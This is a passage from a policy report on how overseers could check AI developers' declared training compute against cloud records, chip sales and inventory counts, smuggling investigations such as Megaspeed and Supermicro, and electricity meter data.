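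Foreign customers have further reasons to object. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues also mention that the US government used a surveillance law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A customer in Europe or Asia could reasonably doubt that a US provider's records would be used only for AI regulation.

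If only one country imposed these duties, customers could move to providers elsewhere. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They also consider allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that join, though they accept that this could hurt the US chip industry. Moving is probably hardest for the largest customers, which matter most, because few providers anywhere can supply 100,000 chips at short notice.

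Heim and colleagues judge record keeping to be "highly feasible" because providers already collect most of the data. They based this on documents and interviews and did not compare a real developer's declaration with a provider's records, so their judgment is little evidence of how often honest declarations would fail to match.

### What became of the US rules

The United States began to build part of this scheme under Executive Order 14110. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run "Customer Identification Programs". Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the definition of such models could cover every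 sufficiently large model, and that the rule left the technical details to the Secretary of Commerce. According to Mondaq, providers would have had a year after the rule became final to set up their programs.

The rule never became final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed, not enacted. It would not have covered American developers, who were supposed to report their own large runs under the since-revoked executive order.

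A different rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It is an export control issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that regulates technology exports. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries when they aren't allowed to buy them.

Under the rule, a seller needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows the site will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its numbers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it. At the example developer's speed, that many chips would take more than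 14 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than those that must notify the EU.

To show it didn't know about such customers, the seller has to obtain the data center's own customer checks, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data center refuses, the Bureau presumes the seller knew. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that customer checks are now effectively mandatory for foreign data centers that want advanced US chips. Sites already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

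These checks should produce good evidence of who rents large clusters abroad, including affiliates that use another name. But the rule doesn't require data centers to record chip-hours or training runs, and sellers must be able to produce the customer checks but don't have to file them routinely. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers, but a company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers might stay below the threshold at every one.

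The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so it doesn't help an overseer check what OpenAI or Anthropic rents there. It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

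### Attributing rented chips from public evidence

Outsiders without access to invoices have to rely on company announcements to work out who uses a cluster. Epoch AI's ownership figures are a poor check on a developer's declaration because they leave out the chips the developer rents. The terms of many leases are private, so it is hard to match rented chips to the companies that use them.

A list of chip owners can leave out a very large amount of the compute a developer leases. Anthropic has announced a lease of "more than 300 megawatts" and over 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The *Compute Index* lists 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s at the site, so Anthropic has leased nearly all of it. A list of owners would show these chips under SpaceXAI, and anyone who used it to check Anthropic's declaration would miss about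 1.9 billion chip-hours a year, enough for some 240 runs of 10^25 FLOP if all the chips were H100s.

The power and chip figures in the announcement are consistent with each other. They come to about 1.4 kW per chip, close to what an H100 needs with its share of the server and network. The price is harder to explain. Press reports put it at $1.25 billion a month, which neither company has announced. Divided among 220,000 chips, that is about $7.80 per chip-hour, nearly three times the H100 rental index. The contract would show whether the reports are wrong or the payment covers more than these chips. It may cover more, since State of AI Report also lists Anthropic as a renter at SpaceXAI's newer site, Colossus 2.

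Oracle has published more than most providers about a single customer's site. Oracle (2025) named OpenAI as its partner in a cluster in Abilene, Texas, and described the cluster's network, which can connect hundreds of thousands of chips across several data centers. In September 2026, Oracle announced that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI cloud customers since the end of its previous quarter. On the earnings call, Magouyrk said that 131,000 GPUs had gone to Abilene during the quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. The customer had received six of the site's eight buildings, with 618 MW of capacity. He also said, "The recently released GPT-6 Astra was trained at our site in Abilene."

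An overseer could check a declaration from OpenAI against these statements. The declaration should include Abilene, place at least part of GPT-6 Astra's training there, and show a large increase in chips over the summer of 2026. Executives tend to present their company's progress favorably, but false statements to investors carry legal risks, so these figures deserve more weight than those in an ordinary press release.

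They still leave a wide range for the number of chips. The two quarters' deliveries add up to about 200,000. Oracle's deliveries to all customers averaged roughly 350 GPUs per megawatt, and at that rate the six buildings would hold about 220,000. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 24,000 GB300s in a 50 MW cluster, the buildings would hold nearly 300,000. Part of the gap may come from how each company counts megawatts, since one might include cooling and the other only IT power.

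Delivery dates don't show when the chips started work either. State of AI Report lists the 131,000 chips as "installing", treats the number as a minimum, and notes that Oracle didn't name the type of chip on the call. If all of them had started a month later than an overseer assumed, the overseer's estimate would be about 96 million chip-hours too high.

Stock market filings sometimes include the contract. In September 2026 the cloud company Nscale filed an S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public in the United States. One exhibit concerns 2,304 GB200s in Glomfjord, Norway, and names the renter as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. The service was due to start in August 2025, but State of AI Report found no confirmation that it did. An overseer would need Nscale's invoices to find out whether Spring received the chips, and would have to check who owns Spring to learn which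 developer, if any, was behind it.

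## Chip sales, shipments and inventory counts

A developer that owns its chips gets no cloud bill for using them, but the seller has a record of the sale. Sales records can show how many chips the developer should have, which limits how much computing it could have done, but they can't show what it ran.

Chip sales records also help when a developer rents its chips. If a cloud provider bills for 60,000 chips but bought only 40,000, either it is reselling another company's capacity or its bills are wrong.

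### The paper trail of a chip

An AI chip changes hands several times before it does any work, and most of the companies that handle it keep some record:

- Fabrication and packaging: a factory such as TSMC's makes the chips on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant joins each one to its memory. Their output sets an upper limit on how many chips of each type exist.
- The designer's sale: according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, so its invoice often names a company that will never use the chips.
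- Server assembly: a company such as Supermicro or Dell builds the chips into servers. Its invoices may count servers or racks, so the overseer needs the model number to work out how many chips each contains.
- Customs: the importer declares what the goods are, what they are worth and who will receive them. The description can be false. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a think tank in Washington, mentions sellers who relabeled shipments as tea or toys.
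- Installation: the data center notes each server's serial number and position. The owner or its landlord writes this record.
- Resale: the two parties have a contract, and the tax authority may have an invoice.
- Retirement: a recycler may certify that it destroyed the chips, or the owner may simply take them off its books.

Chip records are probably most reliable until the first buyer takes delivery, because few companies make advanced chips and those companies need accurate counts to get paid. After that, the overseer depends more on what the owner reports.

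Records kept for other purposes can fill some gaps. Invoices held by China's tax authority show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out servers, sold about 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices don't show where Sharetronic got them.

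Authorities can also lose track of hardware once it crosses a border. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said the authorities did not know whether the servers had stayed there, and he had to ask Malaysia and the United States for further information (Fortune, 2025).

### The chip balance

The overseer can combine these records in one sum:

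opening stock + purchases − transfers − retirements = chips that should be present

Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100s owns all of them, and an inspector counts them at the end of the year.

| Item | Chips | Best outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 | Last year's count |
| Purchases | + 50,000 | Suppliers' invoices and delivery notes |
| Transfers to other companies | − 6,000 | The recipients' records |
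| Retirements | − 4,000 | Recyclers' records, with serial numbers |
| Chips that should be present | 100,000 | |
| Chips the inspector finds | 97,000 | |
| Missing | 3,000 | |

The 3,000 missing chips could supply 26 million chip-hours in a year, enough for three runs of 10^25 FLOP. But they could instead be in a warehouse, on a truck or at a repair shop, so the overseer should ask for their serial numbers before drawing any conclusion.

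Retirements are the easiest entry to fake. If the developer had moved the 4,000 chips to another site instead of scrapping them as it claimed, the counts would still balance, and the chips could do four more runs of that size each year.

Repairs can make an honest developer's declaration disagree with its supplier's shipping records. When the supplier replaces a faulty chip, its records show another delivery, but the developer's stock hasn't grown. The overseer has to match each replacement with the chip that was returned.

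The opening stock is hardest to establish in the first year, when there is no earlier count. The overseer would have to reconstruct it from several years of purchases, and any old chips it missed would be left out of the balance in every later year. A purchase the developer leaves out of its books has the same effect, so the purchase figure should come from suppliers.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales and ownership

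Suppliers' invoices are confidential, so outside researchers have to work from published accounts. Epoch AI starts mainly with the revenue that chip vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report. It uses earnings calls, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many chips that revenue represents, then divides the chips among owners based on reports of large purchases and vendors' statements about their customers.

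Because both steps involve guesswork, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models, which repeat the calculation many times with each uncertain input drawn at random from a plausible range. It publishes the median result, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It widens the interval where it has little evidence, as for Oracle's share of Nvidia's chips before 2025. Some of its figures have no interval because it has no Monte Carlo model for them.

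An overseer who used these estimates would have to allow for several gaps:

- Vendors count revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The chips may start work months later.
- A significant minority of chips belongs to "other" owners that Epoch AI doesn't break down, including many smaller cloud companies.
- The ownership figures don't show which country the chips are in.
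- For a few owners, such as xAI with its Colossus site, Epoch AI infers the number of chips from the capacity of the data center. An overseer who then "confirmed" that number with the site's power supply would be using the same evidence twice.

The world's total stock is also very large compared with any one developer's. Epoch AI's figures imply that it was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. A 1% error in that total would be 220,000 H100e, more than twice what the example developer owns. Such public estimates can expose a wildly implausible declaration from a large company, but they are too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster of 10,000 chips.

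### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 catalogued

The best-documented attempt to check chip purchases against an inventory concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers including Alibaba. US rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, but American officials suspected Megaspeed of sending some of the chips to China.

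Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records described by Thairath Online. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

For the inventory figure, Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Bloomberg reported both numbers, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes them.

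The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to be Blackwells. At the example developer's speed, that capacity would be enough for about 120 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year.

Smuggling is only one possible explanation for the gap. Customs data would count a chip twice if it entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia. Some chips may also have arrived after Nvidia's count. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Malaysian records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025. Its source is a Bloomberg investigation that Stanciuc had not independently verified. If the import total includes those GB300s but the inventory doesn't, the gap falls to about 32,000.

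In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked additional warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Nvidia's internal review found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed denied any illegal transfers.

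Later reporting made Nvidia's count less convincing. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Stanciuc also reported Bloomberg's finding that 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners were missing from the sales count Nvidia gave officials. If inspectors worked from that sales count, they may never have looked for those chips.

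Nvidia also had an interest in the result, because the chips were its own products and Megaspeed was a large customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive.

### What investigators did about Megaspeed

Official inspections didn't settle the matter either. An American official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes, according to an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that Megaspeed could ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection.

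The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed.

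*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a less orderly account from The New York Times. Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025, saying a senior official had given him permission to contact them about the case. Some officials thought this could taint the investigation, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

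Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop deliveries to Megaspeed. Shipping records show that hardware worth more than $800 million reached the company's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Nvidia says the block remains in place and that the Commerce Department has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. It has not explained the other shipments. They may have come through a server maker or distributor, and the block would work only if those companies also applied Nvidia's list.

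Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any of the imported chips left the country. The ministry said Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips since July 2025 and has never given one to Megaspeed's subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Export records that match the imports would be the most direct evidence about the gap, but smugglers would presumably have described the chips as something else.

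On 23 November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and later said it was conducting an internal investigation.

### The Supermicro indictment

The Supermicro case concerns the server maker, an earlier point in the trail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to the company with diverting servers to China, including cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. When Fortune (2026) reported on the case in May, prosecutors had not named Supermicro itself or any of its other executives.

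Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion in servers went to a sham company in Southeast Asia, and that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the sham company's orders went on to China through brokers, but it does not give a full count. For comparison, Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes 1,776 H100s sold by a company called Hao Global, which a plea deal describes as believed to have reached China.

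Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the sham company did not have the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. Comparing its orders with its floor space and power supply could have exposed the scheme to an overseer without anyone tracking individual servers.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the 282,000 H100e of computing capacity on Epoch AI's list. If either case turned out to be mostly innocent, the total for known cases would fall sharply.

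### Estimates of smuggling to China

Epoch AI used this list in April 2026 to estimate how much computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and then reach a user in China (resale).

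Epoch AI starts its diversion estimate with the known cases, then lowers it to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. For example, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. It then scales up the result to account for undetected cases.

This last step, dividing by the detection rate, has the largest effect on the range of the estimate. If the genuine known cases came to 100,000 H100e, the total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI uses rates of roughly 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10–60%), with a median of about 25%. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for AI chips.

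For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that didn't pass through such sellers.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
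| Epoch AI, resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 only | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

Epoch AI averages random draws from its two estimates, which narrows the combined interval. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are mostly unrelated, but they may be related because both estimates rely on press reports and probably include some of the same chips.

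In June 2025, CNAS published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 (the table shows the figure in H100e). It modeled small shell companies that buy from resellers and larger front companies that pose as cloud providers. Its researchers also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock on offer implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warn that this data is probably unreliable.

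ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward to 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved newer and faster chips. The medians are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from the same work.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual transactions. Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also used Asian trade data to find 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025.

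Those shipments are worth about 0.5% of the value prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Public trade records can give an investigator good leads but are a poor way to estimate a total.

C4ADS used corporate records to trace Megaspeed's ultimate owners and found an ownership network that may have ties to China. Nvidia had said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Both statements could be true if the ties are indirect.

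### Counting one domestic developer's chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain because researchers have to guess how many buyers they don't know about. These estimates matter a good deal when judging how many chips a covert state project could obtain. Checking a known domestic developer is easier because the overseer knows whose purchases to look for and can require suppliers to list them.

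An overseer could model its requests on the Commerce Department's request to Nvidia, asking Nvidia, the main server makers and their distributors to list every delivery to the developer, its affiliates and its data center landlords, with serial numbers. Comparing the lists would show any differences between Nvidia's and a server maker's, as there may have been for Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises distributors and resellers to expect requests that cover indirect sales, and notes that investigators may examine a buyer's transactions through its supplier before contacting the buyer.

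Google and other companies that design their own chips need a slightly different check because no separate chip designer sells to them in the ordinary way. Google still buys chips through Broadcom, which can supply the delivery records.

A developer with complete records would find it hard to explain a discrepancy as large as Megaspeed's. If 37% of the example developer's chips were missing, those chips could do about 40 runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each. But even a count accurate to 1% could miss 1,000 chips, enough for one such run.

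The remaining errors would probably come from chips missing from recent supplier records because they were bought secondhand, came from old stock, or were bought by a company with no obvious link to the developer. Chips abroad are another weak point, but the November 2026 US export rule that restricts remote access may help. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The overseer could compare those reports with the developer's list of sites.

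### Serial-number registers and inspections

A register would make the chip balance much easier to maintain. The chip maker would enter each chip's serial number when it sold the chip, and every later owner would report when the chip moved, changed owners or went out of use. The overseer could then look up which chips a developer should have instead of collecting invoices from every supplier.

In 2025, CNAS proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. This would help track chips abroad, but it wouldn't by itself record every sale between two American companies. In 2026, the think tank IFP was still recommending that the Bureau keep track of sales of US chips.

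Inspectors can check a random sample of chips against the register instead of every chip. If 1% of a developer's 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). At a site with a million chips, the same 1,000 missing chips would be 0.1% of the total, and the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

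The inspector should choose serial numbers from the register and ask the developer to produce those chips. Checking chips chosen on site against the register would never reveal a missing chip, but it is worth doing separately because it can find chips that the developer never declared.

The developer could also move chips between sites ahead of the inspector. A forklift can move even a Blackwell system, which Jensen Huang has argued is hard to smuggle because it weighs nearly two tons. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers to China. One defendant had texted to ask that the driver bring a forklift, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times. Inspecting several sites on the same day, or sealing the servers that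 inspectors have already counted, would make such moves harder.

Nvidia already requires buyers of high-end servers to certify where and how they will use the machines, and to accept in-person inspections. Those requirements didn't prevent the alleged scheme in Taiwan. In another case, listed by Epoch AI, a smuggled $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia.

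### Location checks

One proposed method could also help prove where a chip is. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip over fiber means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. That could distinguish some countries but not neighboring data centers.

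In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help determine where its hardware operates. After questions from the New York Times, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make the tool mandatory for some customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes these customers as specialized AI cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States, and IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) likewise describes them as certain overseas cloud providers.

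Nvidia plans to use the tool to verify chips' identities and locations for the Bureau's inspections, along with physical checks after delivery. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalize customers that ignored it.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet can't respond to a location check, and a developer may have good security reasons to keep a training cluster offline. The overseer would have to send an inspector to find the chips that didn't respond. The requirement also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so the overseer would still need supplier records and a physical count for a domestic developer.

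## Electricity meters, grid filings and on-site generation

Electricity records are better evidence of how much chips were used than a chip count, which can't show whether they sat idle all year. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, and the meter usually belongs to the utility rather than the developer. But electricity records don't identify the computation, because a declared training run, a secret one and a chatbot service can all produce the same bill.

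### Measured load and planned capacity

Only two of the common electricity records measure load, the power a site actually draws. The others concern capacity, the most it could draw. The table ranks all of these records by how much they prove about past computing.

| Record | What it proves | Load or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Interval meter data | Energy the site took from the grid in each hour or quarter-hour | Load |
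| Monthly bills | Energy over the month, and usually the highest draw | Load |
| Substation ratings | The most the grid connection can deliver | Built capacity |
| Air permits for turbines and backup generators | Which generators the operator may install, and often how long it may run them | Permitted capacity |
| Interconnection requests | How much power a developer asked for | Planned capacity |

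Interval data and bills come from the same meter, but interval data also shows when the site used its power. If a developer says a cluster was idle for the first week of March, the overseer can check the interval data for that week. A bill would show only a lower total for the month, which could have other causes.

Substation ratings and generator permits give upper limits on a site's power, often loose ones. Utilities may install a spare transformer in case one fails, and backup generators have spares too, so adding up the ratings can greatly overstate what a site could draw.

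Interconnection requests are the weakest evidence. By late July 2026, large users had requested 474 GW from the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). About 90% of the requests came from data centers. A data center developer can file a request before it has a tenant or the money to build, and can file for the same project in several places. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures meant to screen out speculative projects. Texas also makes applicants disclose their other requests in the state, according to Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers*. Even with these measures, a request for 500 MW is no reason to think an AI developer has understated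 its chips.

### The Harvard study of 403 data centers

When researchers know a data center's capacity but not its load, they can only estimate its electricity use within a wide range. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, Nature Sustainability, 16 November 2026), a Harvard-led study, estimated that 403 of the largest US data centers used between 68 and 99 TWh (1 TWh is 1,000 GWh) in the year to April 2025. The researchers had no meter readings, so they multiplied each site's electrical capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an assumed load factor, the average share of its capacity that a site draws.

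| Load factor | Assumption | Electricity, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, at sites designed for the servers' rated maximum power | 67.7 |
| 0.58 (central case) | Ordinary servers, at sites designed for their measured maximum power | 81.8 |
| 0.663 | An estimate for servers alone, applied to the whole site | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | Sites with a lot of AI training | 98.6 |

Every row uses the same sites and capacities, about 16 GW in total, so the range of 31 TWh comes entirely from the assumed load factor. Meter data would replace that assumption with a measurement. The range is about 20 times what the example developer's 100,000 H100s would use in a year at full power.

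News reports sometimes gave only the central estimate. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) put electricity use at the state's 142 sites at 21.4 TWh, but the estimate ranges from about 18 TWh with the lowest load factor to about 26 TWh with the highest.

The preprint's capacity figures come mostly from Baxtel, a company that sells data center information. The researchers bought a list of 675 sites from Baxtel, matched addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, looked at aerial images of each site, and kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish. Baxtel had capacity figures for all but six of these. For those six, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate capacity from floor area, climate and grid region. Leaving them out changes the total by only 1%.

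The model would be a poor way to check a single developer. In a test on a type of climate absent from its training data, it explained only 28% of the variation in capacity between sites.

The images helped confirm that each address had a building that could be a large data center, but they could not confirm the building's load. Guidi and colleagues checked the load factor with a separate calculation from typical PUEs in different climates, which they describe as an order-of-magnitude calibration. It gave an average of 0.59, close to their central case, but other assumptions they considered would raise it to 0.71. The central case and the check both draw on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figures for how busy ordinary servers are, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

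The published version kept the electricity range but cut the central estimate of carbon dioxide emissions from about 45 million metric tons to 25.7 million. The Vanguard USA's *Study* quotes the lower figure from the abstract. Brownstein notes in Harvard's press release that the paper doesn't separate AI from other computing. A confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from publishing the list of sites.

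For sites that train AI models, the preprint cites load factors of about 0.62 to 0.75. At those load factors, a site with 200 MW of capacity would use between 1,090 and 1,310 GWh a year. The difference between those two figures could power about 150 million H100 chip-hours, or 19 training runs of 10^25 FLOP. An overseer who knew only the site's capacity couldn't rule out any of those runs.

### Converting a meter reading to chip-hours

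With a meter reading, the overseer can run the earlier power formulas backwards:

chip-hours = metered energy ÷ (server power per chip × share of rated power × IT overhead × PUE)

Suppose the example developer's meter shows 1,300 GWh for the year, an average of 148 MW. Each H100 accounts for 1.275 kW of server power at the rated maximum. Guidi and colleagues take a server's measured maximum power to be 85% of its rated maximum. Applying that ratio, adding 14% for other IT equipment and multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 gives 1.48 kWh per chip-hour. At that rate, 1,300 GWh corresponds to 877 million chip-hours, close to the 876 million the developer declared.

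This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it assumes, based on ordinary servers, that the AI servers averaged 85% of their rated power. If they averaged 80%, the same reading would imply 932 million chip-hours, and the extra 56 million would be enough for seven undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP.

The main errors at a site built for AI are, in order of size:

| Source of error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
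|---|---|---|
| Chip type | The overseer assumes H100s, but the site has GB300s | 43% too low, in H100e |
| Power below the rated maximum | The overseer assumes 100% of rated power, but the servers average 85% | 15% too low |
| PUE by season | The overseer uses the annual average of 1.2, but July's PUE is 1.25 | 4% too high for July |
| Non-AI servers on the same meter | The overseer allows 14% for other IT equipment, but it adds 17% | 3% too high |

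The first error is so large because newer chips do more computing per watt. At the efficiency assumed earlier for GB300s, 1,300 GWh would power about 1.5 billion H100e-hours, enough for roughly 80 more runs than the overseer calculated. The overseer can find out which chips the site has from purchase records or an inspection.

To reduce the second error, the overseer could ask the developer to run a known training job on the whole cluster for a day, then leave the cluster idle for an hour. Interval data would show the cluster's power draw in both conditions.

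A PUE of 1.25 in July would add about 6 MW to the example site's average draw, as much as 4,000 H100s would use. An overseer using the annual average PUE might wrongly suspect the developer of running undeclared chips. If the PUE fell to 1.15 for three months in winter, the same mistake could hide 4,000 undeclared H100s, which could complete one run of 10^25 FLOP in that time. Monthly PUE figures would remove most of this error.

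Non-AI servers cause little error at a dedicated AI site but can be the largest source of error at an ordinary cloud campus, where AI chips may share a meter with servers running storage, email and other services for thousands of business customers. In a leased building, the meter may also cover several tenants. The landlord usually has separate readings for each tenant, which the overseer should request.

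Even with these errors, meter data, unlike cloud bills, can help test a developer's claim that it left 100 million chip-hours idle. In the Berkeley figures, an idle ordinary server draws about 34% of its full power. If AI servers do the same, 100 million idle chip-hours would use about 60 GWh, compared with 148 GWh for busy ones. The difference is about 7% of the site's annual energy. The overseer could detect this difference after calibrating the servers' power, but not from their rated maximum power alone.

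### Power plants behind the meter

Some data centers generate their own electricity, which never passes through the utility's meter. A declaration can therefore match the utility's reading exactly and still omit a large amount of compute. If the example developer had a 20 MW gas turbine that the overseer didn't know about, the turbine could supply 175 GWh a year, enough for about 118 million chip-hours, or 15 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

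Cleanview tracks data center projects with their own power plants, and has gone through hundreds of permits, regulatory filings and other documents to find out which projects are real. In a 2026 update, *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, it counts four data centers with their own plants built in the previous 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 GW.

Most of that capacity is at Colossus 1 and 2 near Memphis, which Cleanview lists under SpaceXAI's earlier name, xAI. SpaceXAI has bought or leased dozens of mobile gas turbines since 2024. Satellite images commissioned by Cleanview show nearly 60 of them across the two sites, and Cleanview estimates their total capacity at 1.5 GW. At full power all year, they would generate about 13,100 GWh, more than eight times the example developer's maximum use. They probably generate much less, since operators need spare turbines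 for repairs and breakdowns. Anthropic leases nearly all of Colossus 1, so an overseer checking Anthropic's declaration would need SpaceXAI's fuel and generator records as well as any utility bill.

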